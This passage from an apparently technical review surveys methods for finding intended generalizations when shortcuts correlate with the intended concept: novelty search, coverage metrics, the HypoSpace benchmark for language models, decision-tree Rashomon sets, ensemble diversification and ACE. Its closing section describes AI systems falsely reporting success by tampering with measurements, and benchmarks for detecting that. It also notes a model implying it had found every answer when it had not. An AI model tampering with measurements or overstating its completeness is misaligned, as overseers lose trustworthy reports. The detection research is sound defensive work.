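Another remedy, which Kistemaker and Whiteson attribute to later work by Lehman and Stanley, gives zero novelty to any solution that fails a minimum standard. For classifiers, a natural standard is to fit the source data, but that does not narrow the admissible set. Lehman and Stanley say that pattern classification lacks the physical limits of a maze or a walking robot, and they expect novelty search to need artificial constraints there.

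### Goals that small changes do not reach

Novelty search reaches new descriptors only through mutation, so the size of a mutation has to suit the descriptor. Kistemaker and Whiteson showed this by grouping the squares of their grid into larger cells and giving every position in a cell the same descriptor. When mutations moved a point by at most three squares, cells two squares wide did no harm, but cells five squares wide significantly slowed the search. With mutations of up to six squares, the slowdown began between widths of five and ten, and with mutations of up to 12, between ten and 20. Moves within a wide cell don't change the descriptor, so the search drifts at random until it crosses the border. The bit-string search with merged cells had the same difficulty.

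A descriptor can also give a misleading measure of distance. Two robots that stop on opposite sides of a thin wall have almost the same final position, although one may have had to travel much farther. If many earlier robots stopped on the near side, the first robot to get round the wall gets a low novelty score.

The spiral that Salehi and colleagues studied is an extreme case of this mismatch. On its outermost turns, a point and its neighbour on the next turn are about 0.06 units apart in a straight line but about 5.7 units apart along the curve. The straight-line measure makes the tightly wound spiral look crowded and favours points on its outer edge.

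A large archive corrected this bias because it filled with outer points, which then lost their novelty. A grid archive did not correct it within the experiment's 1,000 generations. If the search drew parents only from the current population, nothing brought it back to the centre. If it drew them from the whole grid, as MAP-Elites does, it rarely picked the one cell from which it could make progress. Salehi and colleagues improved coverage in every run by favouring parents whose recent offspring had landed in empty cells.

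People can also give the search the direction it lacks. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, let a person look at the robots' behaviour in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, pick promising robots, and ask for novel descendants of them. This was three to four times as efficient as novelty search alone. The person adds task knowledge that the descriptor leaves out, so the result doesn't show what an unaided search can find.

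Woolley and Stanley also describe an earlier test with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve images by choosing the ones they like. Visitors had reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When researchers made that picture the target and ran the same evolutionary algorithm 20 times, for 30,000 generations each, no run reproduced it. The algorithm could express the picture, and a short series of mutations led to it, but rewarding resemblance to the target did not lead the search along that path. This is evidence against fitness search rather than novelty search, but it shows that a solution can be reachable through small changes and still be very hard to find.

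### Solutions that the search finds and loses

As soon as each trial ended, Lehman and Stanley checked whether the robot had reached the exit. Their counts therefore measure how often the search produced a solution, but not whether an archive would have kept that solution for later selection.

One of their variations illustrates the difference. They limited the archive to 250 robots, with each new entry replacing the oldest. Novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, so the small archive did not hinder exploration. But if the search had continued without checking for the exit, newer entries would eventually have replaced any successful robot in the archive. The coarse grids have a similar problem. Four squares were enough for the search to reach the exit, but an archive with one place per square would keep only one robot for each quarter of the maze.

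Small archives can also make a search repeat itself. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, simulated a four-legged robot in a large maze and described each path by 16 positions, or 32 numbers. They recalculated the novelty of earlier populations as the search went on. Novelty fell at first, as it should once the search has visited a region, but then rose again, in some cases above its original value, so the search could earn rewards for going back. The problem was smaller with archives of 6,000 solutions than with archives of 2,000, but it remained. These results come from only three runs of each version.

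Their alternative uses no archive. One network with fixed random weights turns each descriptor into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for behaviours the search has visited. A large error means the behaviour is unfamiliar. With this measure, regions the search had already visited were less likely to be scored as new again. However, the second network records only which behaviours are familiar, not the solutions that produced them. The algorithm saves only solutions that pass a test of success.

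### Learning the descriptor from images

Since descriptors are difficult to choose by hand, a network might learn one instead. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a method called STAX. STAX takes five images during each trial and passes them to an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The autoencoder reduces each image to ten numbers, and the resulting 50 numbers form the descriptor. It trains during the search, on images of the behaviours found so far.

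To compare methods, Paolo and colleagues divided each task's hand-written descriptor space into 2,500 cells and counted how many each method reached. STAX had no access to that space.

| Task and hand-written descriptor | Novelty search with that descriptor | STAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a ball: the ball's final position | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Hard maze: the robot's final position | 82.2% | 80.3% |
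| Arm with 20 joints: the tip's final position | 93.3% | 78.2% |
| The same arm, with only the tip visible to STAX | 93.3% | 86.6% |

Training the autoencoder was necessary for these results. An autoencoder with fixed random weights covered significantly less in all three tasks and did especially badly at pushing the ball.

In the first two tasks, the learned descriptor was almost as good as the hand-written one. In the arm task, it was worse because the images showed the whole arm. STAX devoted search effort to different ways of bending the joints, which did not count towards coverage. When Paolo and colleagues removed everything but the tip from the images, coverage rose by more than eight points. However, this edit built in the knowledge that only the tip mattered, which the hand-written descriptor also expresses.

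Learning the descriptor therefore reduced the designer's work, but part of the prior knowledge was now in the images, because someone still has to decide where the camera points, what it shows and when it takes a picture. The method for deriving descriptors from a list of objects similarly depends on which objects and properties the designer lists. Autoencoder training also rewards accurate reconstruction, so a detail that fills only a few pixels may have little influence on the descriptor, even if it separates the intended behaviour from a shortcut.

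The learned descriptor may still have been better for some purposes, despite its lower score for the arm. If the designers had intended a particular posture of the whole arm, a descriptor based on the tip's position would have grouped that posture with many others, while the one learned from images might have kept it separate. A coverage score in one descriptor space can't show which descriptor is better for finding a behaviour that the space doesn't represent.

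### How counting rules change coverage

Even with a fixed descriptor, coverage depends on what counts as a filled cell. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites to evolve half-second synthetic sounds. Their descriptor came from YAMNet, an existing network that scores a sound against 521 categories. Each category was a cell, and a sound's quality in that cell was YAMNet's confidence that it belonged to the category.

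In the standard version, a new sound was placed in every cell that was empty or held a sound that scored lower there. The first sound therefore filled all 521 cells, so coverage was 100% from the start. In another version, each sound could be placed only in the cell for the category to which YAMNet gave its highest confidence score. Coverage then averaged 57.4% over ten runs, or about 299 cells.

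The 100% figure is almost no evidence that the sounds are varied, since a single sound can fill every cell. A cell for barking dogs counts as full even if YAMNet gives the sound in it a near-zero score for that category. The 57.4% figure is more informative, but a filled cell still means only that YAMNet scored the sound higher for that category than for the other 520. The rule for filling cells also affected the search, because the stored sounds are the parents of later ones. The runs with the stricter rule ended with fewer distinct sounds and a lower QD-score.

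Coverage is also measured only over YAMNet's categories, which the network learned from a collection of labelled recordings. Jónsson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on YAMNet may restrict the search. A new kind of sound that fits none of the categories has no cell of its own, so even a strict count of 100% would not show that the archive contained it.

Measured coverage also depends on the size of the cells. Salehi and colleagues reported full coverage for novelty search in the deceptive maze, using a grid of 36 cells. Paolo and colleagues reported 82.2% in a maze of the same kind, using 2,500 cells. The robots and settings also differed, but a search can fill all 36 large cells and still leave many of the smaller ones empty.

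Paolo and colleagues counted every cell that a solution reached during the search, whether or not the search kept the solution. In its exploration phase, STAX adds only five of every 200 new controllers to its novelty archive. The 90.8% coverage therefore measures the cells the search visited, and the final archive may represent fewer.

A search can reach its goal even when its coverage is low. Salehi and colleagues summarised each of the four-legged robot's paths by six numbers and divided the resulting space into 135,000 cells. Every version of the search covered well under a thousandth of the cells, but all of them found a path through the three target areas within their first hundred generations, helped by a reward for each area the robot visited.

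## Tests against a complete list of admissible hypotheses

In a small enough problem, a program can list every admissible hypothesis. Researchers can then count how many a search found and see which it missed, without first deciding which one the designers intended. By contrast, researchers who planted shortcuts knew only one or two of the admissible hypotheses, and those who built mazes knew where the exit was.

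A complete list also contains the intended concept if the class includes that concept and the concept fits the source data to within the allowed error.

### Three problems with countable answers

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of such problems for large language models. For each problem, a program lists every hypothesis that fits some observations. The model then proposes hypotheses one at a time, and another program checks them against the observations, so nobody has to judge the answers.

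The causal task asks for diagrams of arrows between labelled nodes, with no loops. Disturbing a node affects every node reachable from it along the arrows. Suppose disturbing A affects B and C, disturbing B affects only C, and disturbing C affects nothing. The diagram needs arrows from A to B and from B to C, but a direct arrow from A to C is optional, so two diagrams fit.

In the block task, the model receives a top view showing which squares of a grid hold blocks, and outputs a possible height for each stack. With three occupied squares, a limit of three layers and no floating blocks, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible structures, which is the size of the list at the hardest standard level.

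The Boolean task is modelled on genetics. Each parent either has or lacks a trait, and the model proposes formulas, built from operators such as AND, OR and NOT, that predict the trait in the offspring. The checker treats "x AND y" and "y AND x" as the same formula, but it counts "x" and "x AND (x OR y)" as different, although they always give the same result. This distinction makes sense if the formulas stand for different biological mechanisms, but it matters less for predictions. In one test, 40 formulas fit a single observation. With two binary inputs, those formulas can represent at most eight different rules, so a search could find a small share of the formulas and still find every rule.

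Let N be the number of proposals and M the number of hypotheses on the list. Chen and colleagues report three measures:

- Validity = (proposals that fit the observations) / N
- Uniqueness = (different proposals, valid or not) / N
- Recovery = (different valid proposals) / M

Suppose the list has ten hypotheses and a model makes ten proposals. Eight are valid, but they include only two different hypotheses, each proposed four times. The other two proposals are invalid and different from each other. Validity is 80%, uniqueness is 40% and recovery is 20%.

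### How much of the list language models recover

The table shows recovery at the easiest and hardest standard levels of each task, with N equal to M.

| Model and version date | Causal graphs | Blocks | Boolean formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 98.8% | 100% → 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 95.1% | 100% → 47.4% |
| Grok-4, July 2025 | 100% → 99.8% | 100% → 99.8% | 89.3% → 36.5% |
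| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 98.2% → 79.5% | 96.3% → 85.2% | 82.9% → 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 77.5% → 51.1% | 100% → 48.7% | 69.9% → 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 60.9% → 6.7% | 59.3% → 14.3% | 38.1% → 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | 24.0% → 2.3% | 18.5% → 6.0% | 29.0% → 11.0% |

There appear to be no published results for later models, so these figures describe systems more than a year old and don't set a limit on current ones.

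The causes of low recovery varied by model and task. GPT-4o mostly repeated itself on the hardest causal problems, where 72.8% of its proposals were valid but only 22.9% differed from its earlier ones. On the same problems, only 10.4% of Llama's proposals were valid. On the hardest Boolean problems, the weaker models mainly repeated formulas, while the stronger ones also broke the task's rules or contradicted the observations.

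The best models did so well on causal graphs and blocks that Chen and colleagues tested three of them against longer lists. Every proposal was still valid, but the models recovered a smaller share of the hypotheses. With 160 causal graphs, GPT-5 recovered 71.2%, Gemini 72.4% and Grok-4 57.7%. With 125 block structures, GPT-5 recovered 75.2%, Gemini 64.8% and Grok-4 79.2%. A user who checked only validity would see a perfect score in all six cases, even though 21% to 42% of the list was missing.

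A model's signs that it has finished are not reliable either. In the test with 40 formulas, GPT-4o stopped after finding nine, and its wording suggested that it had covered every possibility. Gemini stopped at 23 and Grok-4 at 22, after both indicated that they had found enough.

### Why more draws may not help

Suppose a generator produces a particular hypothesis with probability p on each draw, independently of earlier draws. As in the calculation for uniform sampling of behaviours, N draws all miss it with probability

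(1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of finding the hypothesis, N must be large enough to bring the expression down to 0.05:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.00001, that is about 300,000 draws.

Adding up the chance of finding each hypothesis gives the expected number found:

Σ_h [ 1 − (1 − p(h))^N ].

Chen and colleagues simplify this by splitting the list into a head of K likely hypotheses, which together have probability α, and a tail that contains the rest. The search can find at most K different hypotheses in the head. On average, N(1 − α) draws land in the tail, and each finds at most one new hypothesis there. The expected number found is therefore at most

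K + N(1 − α).

If a generator puts 99% of its probability on 10 of 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 draws yield on average at most 20 distinct hypotheses (10 + 1,000 × 0.01), or 2% of the list. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 990, finding the whole list takes about 740,000 draws on average, compared with about 7,500 if all 1,000 were equally likely.

If p = 0, no number of draws is enough. A hypothesis may have zero probability in practice under one prompt but not under another, so p depends on the prompt and sampling settings as well as the language model.

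For the longer lists, the formula implies that a program picking at random from the complete list, with repeats allowed, would recover about 63% of the entries if it made as many picks as the list has entries. GPT-5 did somewhat better than this baseline on both tasks, and Grok-4 did worse on causal graphs. But the benchmark's prompts include the model's earlier proposals, so the models, unlike the random program, could try to avoid repeats. For the same reason, the formulas describe the benchmark only approximately.

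Chen and colleagues also tested three models on the hardest Boolean problems with three times as many proposals. Recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 points for GPT-4o and about 10 points for Gemini. Extra proposals can't remove a hypothesis a run has already found, so the declines must reflect differences between runs. Changing the settings that control output randomness didn't consistently help either.

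### Whether the missing hypotheses are out of reach

A model may never produce a hypothesis because it can't, or because it is more likely to produce others. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, distinguished between these explanations using logic puzzles with two, four or six known solutions. Each puzzle involves matching five items to five values, with some pairings ruled out. They gave each puzzle to several open-weight models from 2025, including Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo 3.1 32B, and analysed 32 answers per puzzle.

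On the six-solution puzzles, the most frequent solution made up 58–72% of valid answers, compared with an expected 26% under uniform sampling. The solutions that come last in a search by item name appeared only 4–10% of the time on average. But when Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution possible, the models found it in 95–100% of cases on average, even if it had been rare before. The models could therefore produce the rare solutions, but didn't often do so without the added facts. Those facts also make the puzzle easier, so this result doesn't show that the models considered the rare solutions the first time.

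The models' answers were partly predictable. They tended to answer as if they filled the item with the fewest remaining options first, tried values in the order the prompt gave them, and reported the first complete solution. Shuffling the prompt between requests, or supplying a random search order, therefore spread the answers more evenly. This raised the effective share of solutions in use by 26–42 percentage points on these puzzles and lowered validity by at most 3 points. Shuffling worked better than telling the models to choose at random.

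Combining different models helps less than one might expect, because their most frequent answers are often the same. Any two of the three main models had the same most frequent answer on 63–81% of these puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of the two had chosen at random.

### Asking for complex hypotheses separately

In HypoSpace, the models had particular trouble finding long Boolean formulas. Chen and colleagues tried to correct this with stratified decoding, in which they asked the models for formulas with no operators, then one, then two, and so on. The reported percentages correspond to a list of 78 formulas, 49 with at most three operators and 29 with more. The table converts the percentages to counts.

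| Model | Found by ordinary prompting | Found by stratified decoding | Long formulas among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 26 | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Ordinary prompting found none of the 29 long formulas with any model. If the intended concept had been one of them, none of the seven sets would have contained it. Stratified decoding found a few of these formulas.

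Overall recovery rose for four of the seven models, by 3.8 to 9.0 percentage points. It fell for the other three, by as much as 19.2 points, and the average fell slightly. The best result, Grok-4's 29, was below what GPT-5 found with ordinary prompting. The method also divided its proposals among the levels according to how many formulas the complete list had at each, so someone without the list would have to guess the shares.

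### Listing every near-optimal decision tree

The HypoSpace lists are short, but some lists of real classifiers contain billions of entries. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a leaf that gives a label. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every tree whose score is close to the best possible. The score, which should be low, is

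(share of source examples misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves),

where λ is a penalty that favours small trees. A tree is on the list if its score is at most 1 + ε times the best score.

Checking every tree separately would take far too long. TreeFARMS first finds the best score, which fixes the threshold, and then builds trees piece by piece. For each partial tree, it calculates an optimistic score, which assumes that the unfinished parts will make as few errors as possible. If that score is above the threshold, none of the trees that could be completed from it can qualify, so the algorithm drops them all at once.

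Suppose the best score is 0.20, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.22. If a partial tree has four leaves and its finished leaves already misclassify 19% of the examples, its score will be at least 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, however the rest of the tree is completed. That is above the threshold, so the algorithm drops the tree. The list stays complete because the algorithm drops only trees that can't qualify. TreeFARMS also saves a lot of memory by storing each shared subtree only once.

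On Monk2, a dataset with 169 examples and 11 yes-or-no features, TreeFARMS listed about 10^8 trees in 46 seconds. Xin and colleagues ran four ordinary methods for producing varied trees for about the same time. The best of them, which found an optimal tree for each of many random subsamples, found about 14 of the listed trees. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, random forests found qualifying trees at less than a thousandth of TreeFARMS's rate. Many of the trees from these methods were duplicates, and most of the others scored too poorly to qualify. Xin and colleagues could measure how little of the set these methods reached only because they had the complete list.

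These counts exaggerate the number of different rules, since two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and always give the same predictions. But a program can easily search a list of trees for those that satisfy a later preference, such as avoiding a suspect feature.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces SORTeD, an algorithm that produces trees in order of score, up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. A user can stop at any point and still have every tree up to some score, so they don't have to choose ε in advance. But stopping early leaves out an intended concept that fits the labels slightly worse than its rivals.

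PRAXIS gives up guaranteed completeness for speed. As Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, it evaluates a split by quickly completing the tree with a good but imperfect method, and drops the split if the result scores too poorly. A better completion might have qualified, so the algorithm can lose valid trees. On 22 datasets with an exact list for comparison, it found an average of at least 98% of the listed trees at both penalties tested. On one dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took about 34 hours.

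These methods require features with yes-or-no values, so users have to replace a measurement such as temperature with a few cut-offs. If the cut-offs are 37, 38 and 39 degrees, no tree on the list can use 37.8. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) introduced the first exact method that uses the order of continuous values to consider every cut-off in the data. They found that coarse cut-offs can miss many good trees and even important features.

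Complete lists are practical only for some kinds of model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) names sparse trees and rule sets as feasible cases, and describes sampling methods as giving up completeness in order to scale. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that even in these cases the output soon becomes too large to handle. One alternative is to calculate only the extremes of the set, such as the highest and lowest dependence on a feature among all good models.

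### Complete relative to what

An exact list contains the intended concept only if the hypothesis class, the features and the error threshold all allow it. The threshold can greatly affect the list's length. The COMPAS list grew from roughly 265,000 trees with λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 10% to 10^12 with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%.

A complete list can omit the intended concept, as in the factory press example, where the designers meant A AND B (guard closed and button pushed). The source data contain only 00 and 11. Rules A and B each need two leaves, and A AND B needs three. None of the three rules makes any errors, so with λ = 0.01 their scores are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A tolerance of 10% puts the threshold at 0.022, which excludes A AND B. The tolerance would have to be at least 50% to include it. If the labels were noisy and each rule misclassified 20% of the examples, the scores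 would be 0.22, 0.22 and 0.23 and the threshold would be 0.242, so A AND B would qualify. A relative tolerance is therefore strictest when the rules fit the source data perfectly, as they do under complete correlation with clean labels.

Raising the tolerance wouldn't help with PRAXIS, because it skips any split that leaves one side without examples. The tree for AND needs such a split. It tests A and then, if A is true, B, but no source example has A without B, so one leaf is empty. ArborEnum likewise rules out cut-offs that create an empty leaf. Skipping these splits saves time when the purpose is to fit the source data, since they can't reduce source error. But the designers need the empty leaf, because it keeps the press from starting when the guard is closed and nobody has pushed the button.

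Sometimes the evidence shows that a class is too narrow. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), a program learns the words of an invented language by testing candidate meanings from a fixed list against observations. The list couldn't express the meanings of two words. In all 30 runs, the program left both words unresolved and accepted no wrong meaning. Another version gets new candidates from a language model when none are left, and tests them before accepting any. Under complete correlation, the evidence can't show that the class is too narrow in this way, because the shortcut fits every source example and so the list never becomes empty.

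### Which scores can be high when the intended concept is missing

The two-feature example shows how high each measure can be when the intended generalization is not among the hypotheses found. For the first two rows, the archive's descriptor is the share of disputed inputs that a rule labels 1, so A and B fall in the same cell.

| Measure | Highest value without the intended concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
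| Archive coverage (share of cells filled) | 100% | The archive holds A, AND and OR, but the designers meant B |
| QD-score (total quality over the cells) | The maximum | The same archive, because A and B fit the source data equally well |
| Pairwise disagreement | The maximum | The set is {A, B}, but the designers meant AND |
| Validity | 100% | Every proposal is A, but the designers meant B |
| Uniqueness | 100% | The proposals are A, B and OR, but the designers meant AND |
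| Recovery | 1 − 1/M | The same three proposals recover 75% of the list |

A search can produce varied hypotheses and find none of the admissible ones. When Chen and colleagues adapted their benchmark to real data on yeast genes, Claude Opus 4 scored 85.7% on uniqueness but recovered none of the admissible hypotheses, because all its proposals contradicted the data. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered all of them.

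*Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) measured containment directly, in a task where a system uses several hypotheses to search for the category that matches a fact. Prompting for diverse hypotheses reduced the overlap between their results because it made each hypothesis worse, and it also reduced the chance that any of them found the right category.

Recovery is the only measure in the table whose maximum score guarantees that the search found the intended concept, and only if the list includes that concept. Below 100%, recovery equals the probability that the search found the intended concept if every hypothesis on the list is equally likely to be the intended one or equally likely to be missed. Neither is a safe assumption for language models that favour short formulas. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5 recovered 61.2% of the short Boolean formulas and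 none of the long ones, or 38.5% of all 78.

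## Evidence from natural data and applied tasks

Researchers don't plant the shortcuts in tissue images from real hospitals, and they can't list every admissible classifier. They can still measure the best member's error on labelled target images, but without a known rival they can't tell whether that error is well below the mix rate. Even a very accurate classifier may rely on a shortcut that rarely fails on those images. Accuracy can also rise for other reasons, such as the network adapting to the colours of a new hospital's slides. Higher accuracy on natural data is therefore only indirect evidence that the search found the intended concept.

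### Tumours and household objects

Camelyon17 tests whether a classifier can detect tumours in tissue images. The training, validation and test images come from different hospitals. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on its product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. They used two models for each task and reported results for the one that was more accurate on labelled validation images.

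| Task | Unlabelled images | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | From the test hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Camelyon17 | From another hospital | 80.3% | 88.8% |
| Office-Home | Photographs, as in the test | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Office-Home | Artworks | 51.7% | 51.7% |

D-BAT removed almost two thirds of the errors on Camelyon17, but its gain on Office-Home was within the variation between runs. The two figures for ordinary training, which doesn't use the unlabelled images, differ by 1.3 points, more than D-BAT gained in either row.

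One possible explanation is that Office-Home has no dominant shortcut for D-BAT to avoid. Pagliardini and colleagues observe that D-BAT helps more on the waterbird images, where the spurious correlation is stronger. The number of classes may matter too. The tumour task has only two labels, so whenever one classifier is wrong, a classifier that disagrees with it is right. On Office-Home, 64 other labels remain, and the penalty for agreement doesn't favour the correct one.

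It is also unclear how much of the Camelyon17 gain came from disagreement. Pagliardini and colleagues tried six weights for the disagreement term, and the smallest, one millionth, worked best. At that weight, the term's gradient with respect to the second model's log-odds on an unlabelled image is at most 0.000001. For a source image that the model already labels correctly with 99% confidence, the classification loss has a gradient of 0.01, ten thousand times larger. The disagreement term could still affect which solution training finds among those that fit the source data equally well. But the ResNet-50 network they used also rescales its internal signals using averages over the images it processes, so showing it images from a new hospital might help even if the disagreement term did nothing. A control run with the same unlabelled images and a weight of zero would separate these explanations.

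Lee and colleagues reported 90.4% for DivDis on Camelyon17, using about 456,000 labelled and 600,000 unlabelled images. The unlabelled images came from the validation hospital, so the most comparable D-BAT figure is 88.8%, not 93.1%. Five other methods that use unlabelled images scored between 67.7% and 86.7%. The best of these, NoisyStudent, trains a network on labels assigned by an earlier one and doesn't search for rival hypotheses. It scored 3.7 points below DivDis, and both scores varied by almost two points between runs. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

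### Disagreement on a thousand classes

DivDis and D-BAT need a separate set of unlabelled images, and comparing every pair of models takes a lot of computation when the ensemble is large. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoided both problems to work with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Their method, SED, instead encourages models to disagree on difficult training images. It compares one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained network.

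SED multiplies the disagreement penalty on each image by

(ensemble's loss on the image) / (average loss in the batch)².

Suppose an image's loss is four times the average. Early in training, when the average might be 5, the weight is 20/25 = 0.8. Later, when the average has fallen to 0.5, the weight is 2/0.25 = 8. The penalty therefore grows as the ensemble's predictions become more reliable.

This design can't separate the shortcut from the intended concept if they agree on every training image, because two models that disagree on one of those images can't both be right about it. SED needs training images on which the plausible rules already differ.

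Rubinstein and colleagues tested five-member ensembles on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They reported the accuracy of each ensemble's best member, chosen using the test labels, and the accuracy of the members' averaged predictions.

| Method | Best member | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 44.9% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary ensemble with varied training settings | 45.4% | 46.5% |
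| DivDis | 40.8% | 41.8% |
| D-BAT's penalty with joint training | 44.3% | 45.2% |
| SED | 45.3% | 48.7% |

The best member's score is the relevant measure of whether the set contains the intended generalization, and SED barely improved it. Varying ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, did just as well. With 50 models, SED's averaged predictions scored 53.8%, but its best member scored only 45.8%.

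Averaging predictions can help even when no member of the set is close to the intended concept. For example, if three classifiers label three pictures and each gets a different one wrong, a majority vote gets all three right, although each classifier gets only two. Adding the averaged prediction to the set as another hypothesis would let SED improve containment somewhat, but that hypothesis would still be wrong on almost half of ImageNet-R.

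DivDis and the tested version of D-BAT did worse than an ordinary ensemble even though they used ImageNet-R itself as their unlabelled data. An appendix to *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* reports that the DivDis ensemble scored 45.2% on ImageNet-R, instead of 41.8%, when its unlabelled images came from a different collection. These tests don't show how well the original methods would do at this scale, because all the models shared frozen internal features and D-BAT was trained jointly, which the D-BAT paper had advised against. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, SED and an ordinary ensemble had the same averaged accuracy on ImageNet-R, 20.8%.

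Rubinstein and colleagues also used disagreement to detect unfamiliar images, and SED did this better than the other ensembles. But the version that best detected corrupted images gave five different labels to nearly every ordinary validation image, and its accuracy on those images was 1%. An ensemble can therefore be good at detecting unfamiliar images even when its hypotheses no longer fit the task.

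*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies disagreement training to satellite images and also measures detection of unfamiliar images. In one comparison, two ensembles differed only in a term that rewarded disagreement on blurred images. The term raised a detection score by about two percentage points with one type of network and by less than one point with another. Detection is useful for deciding when to ask a person, but an ensemble's heads can disagree about an unfamiliar image and all be wrong.

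### Finding the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" are completely correlated. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used this task to test a version of ACE in which each hypothesis is a reward function, a rule for which situations earn a reward.

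An agent first trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The ACE agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each level. The algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each function and chose the image that showed the intended goal. Finally, the agent trained for 100,000 more time steps in the new levels, with the corresponding function as its reward.

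| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random movements to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward function | 71.70% |

Each trained agent's score comes from 50,000 levels, so chance differences between levels can't explain the gap. The behaviour also changed as intended. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped over the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

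This is good evidence that the set contained a useful version of the intended goal. The success rate doesn't measure how accurate that version was, because an agent with exactly the right goal can still fall into lava. An agent trained on the true reward with coins in random places would be a useful comparison, but Armstrong and colleagues don't include one. They also give the ordinary agent no extra practice in the new levels, and don't report how often ACE finds the coin when they repeat the whole procedure.

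The test is also easier than many real cases because the intended goal depends on a single feature, the coin, which is a distinct object. The goals "reach a coin at the right-hand end" and "reach either the coin or the right-hand end" fit the same training data. If the designers had intended one of those, neither of the two functions that ACE produced would have matched it.

Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, had a commercial interest in the result. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, another author of the CoinRun paper, founded the company. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that it had recently raised $730,000 at a $24 million valuation and had a patent pending on ACE. The CoinRun paper calls the algorithm proprietary and doesn't describe it in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. Daniels and colleagues published an ACE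 loss for classifiers in 2025, in work that Aligned AI partly funded, but they did not repeat the CoinRun test.

### Detecting false reports of success

An AI system may make a task look successful by interfering with the measurements people use to check it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces datasets for training classifiers to tell real successes from falsely reported ones. The measurements always match the outcome in the trusted examples but sometimes don't in the untrusted ones, for which the classifier gets no labels for the true outcome.

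The correlation is again complete on trusted data, where "the outcome was good" and "all the measurements were positive" give the same labels. Their labels differ only on untrusted data. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of the datasets. One contains short programs that may or may not leave a diamond in a vault, and the other has stories about an AI system with a profit target.

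The score is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

| Method | Diamond programs | Profit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE | Within 1% of probing | Below probing, well above both baselines |
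| DivDis | Below ACE, above both baselines | Further below ACE, above both baselines |

One baseline trained only on the trusted examples, and the other predicted whether all the measurements would be positive. The probing method learned to recognise untrusted examples whose measurements contradicted one another, which can be a sign of failed tampering. ACE and DivDis didn't use these contradictions. Daniels and colleagues therefore suggest that ACE could help with a system skilled enough never to produce them, though they didn't test this.

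ACE's loss also used the knowledge that tampering never occurred when the outcome was good. This solved the selection problem, because the intended head is the one that predicts failure when the heads disagree. The lower bound on the mix rate was 0.1, which matched the roughly 10% of untrusted examples that were false successes. Someone facing an unfamiliar system might not know that tampering is limited to bad outcomes or how common false successes are.

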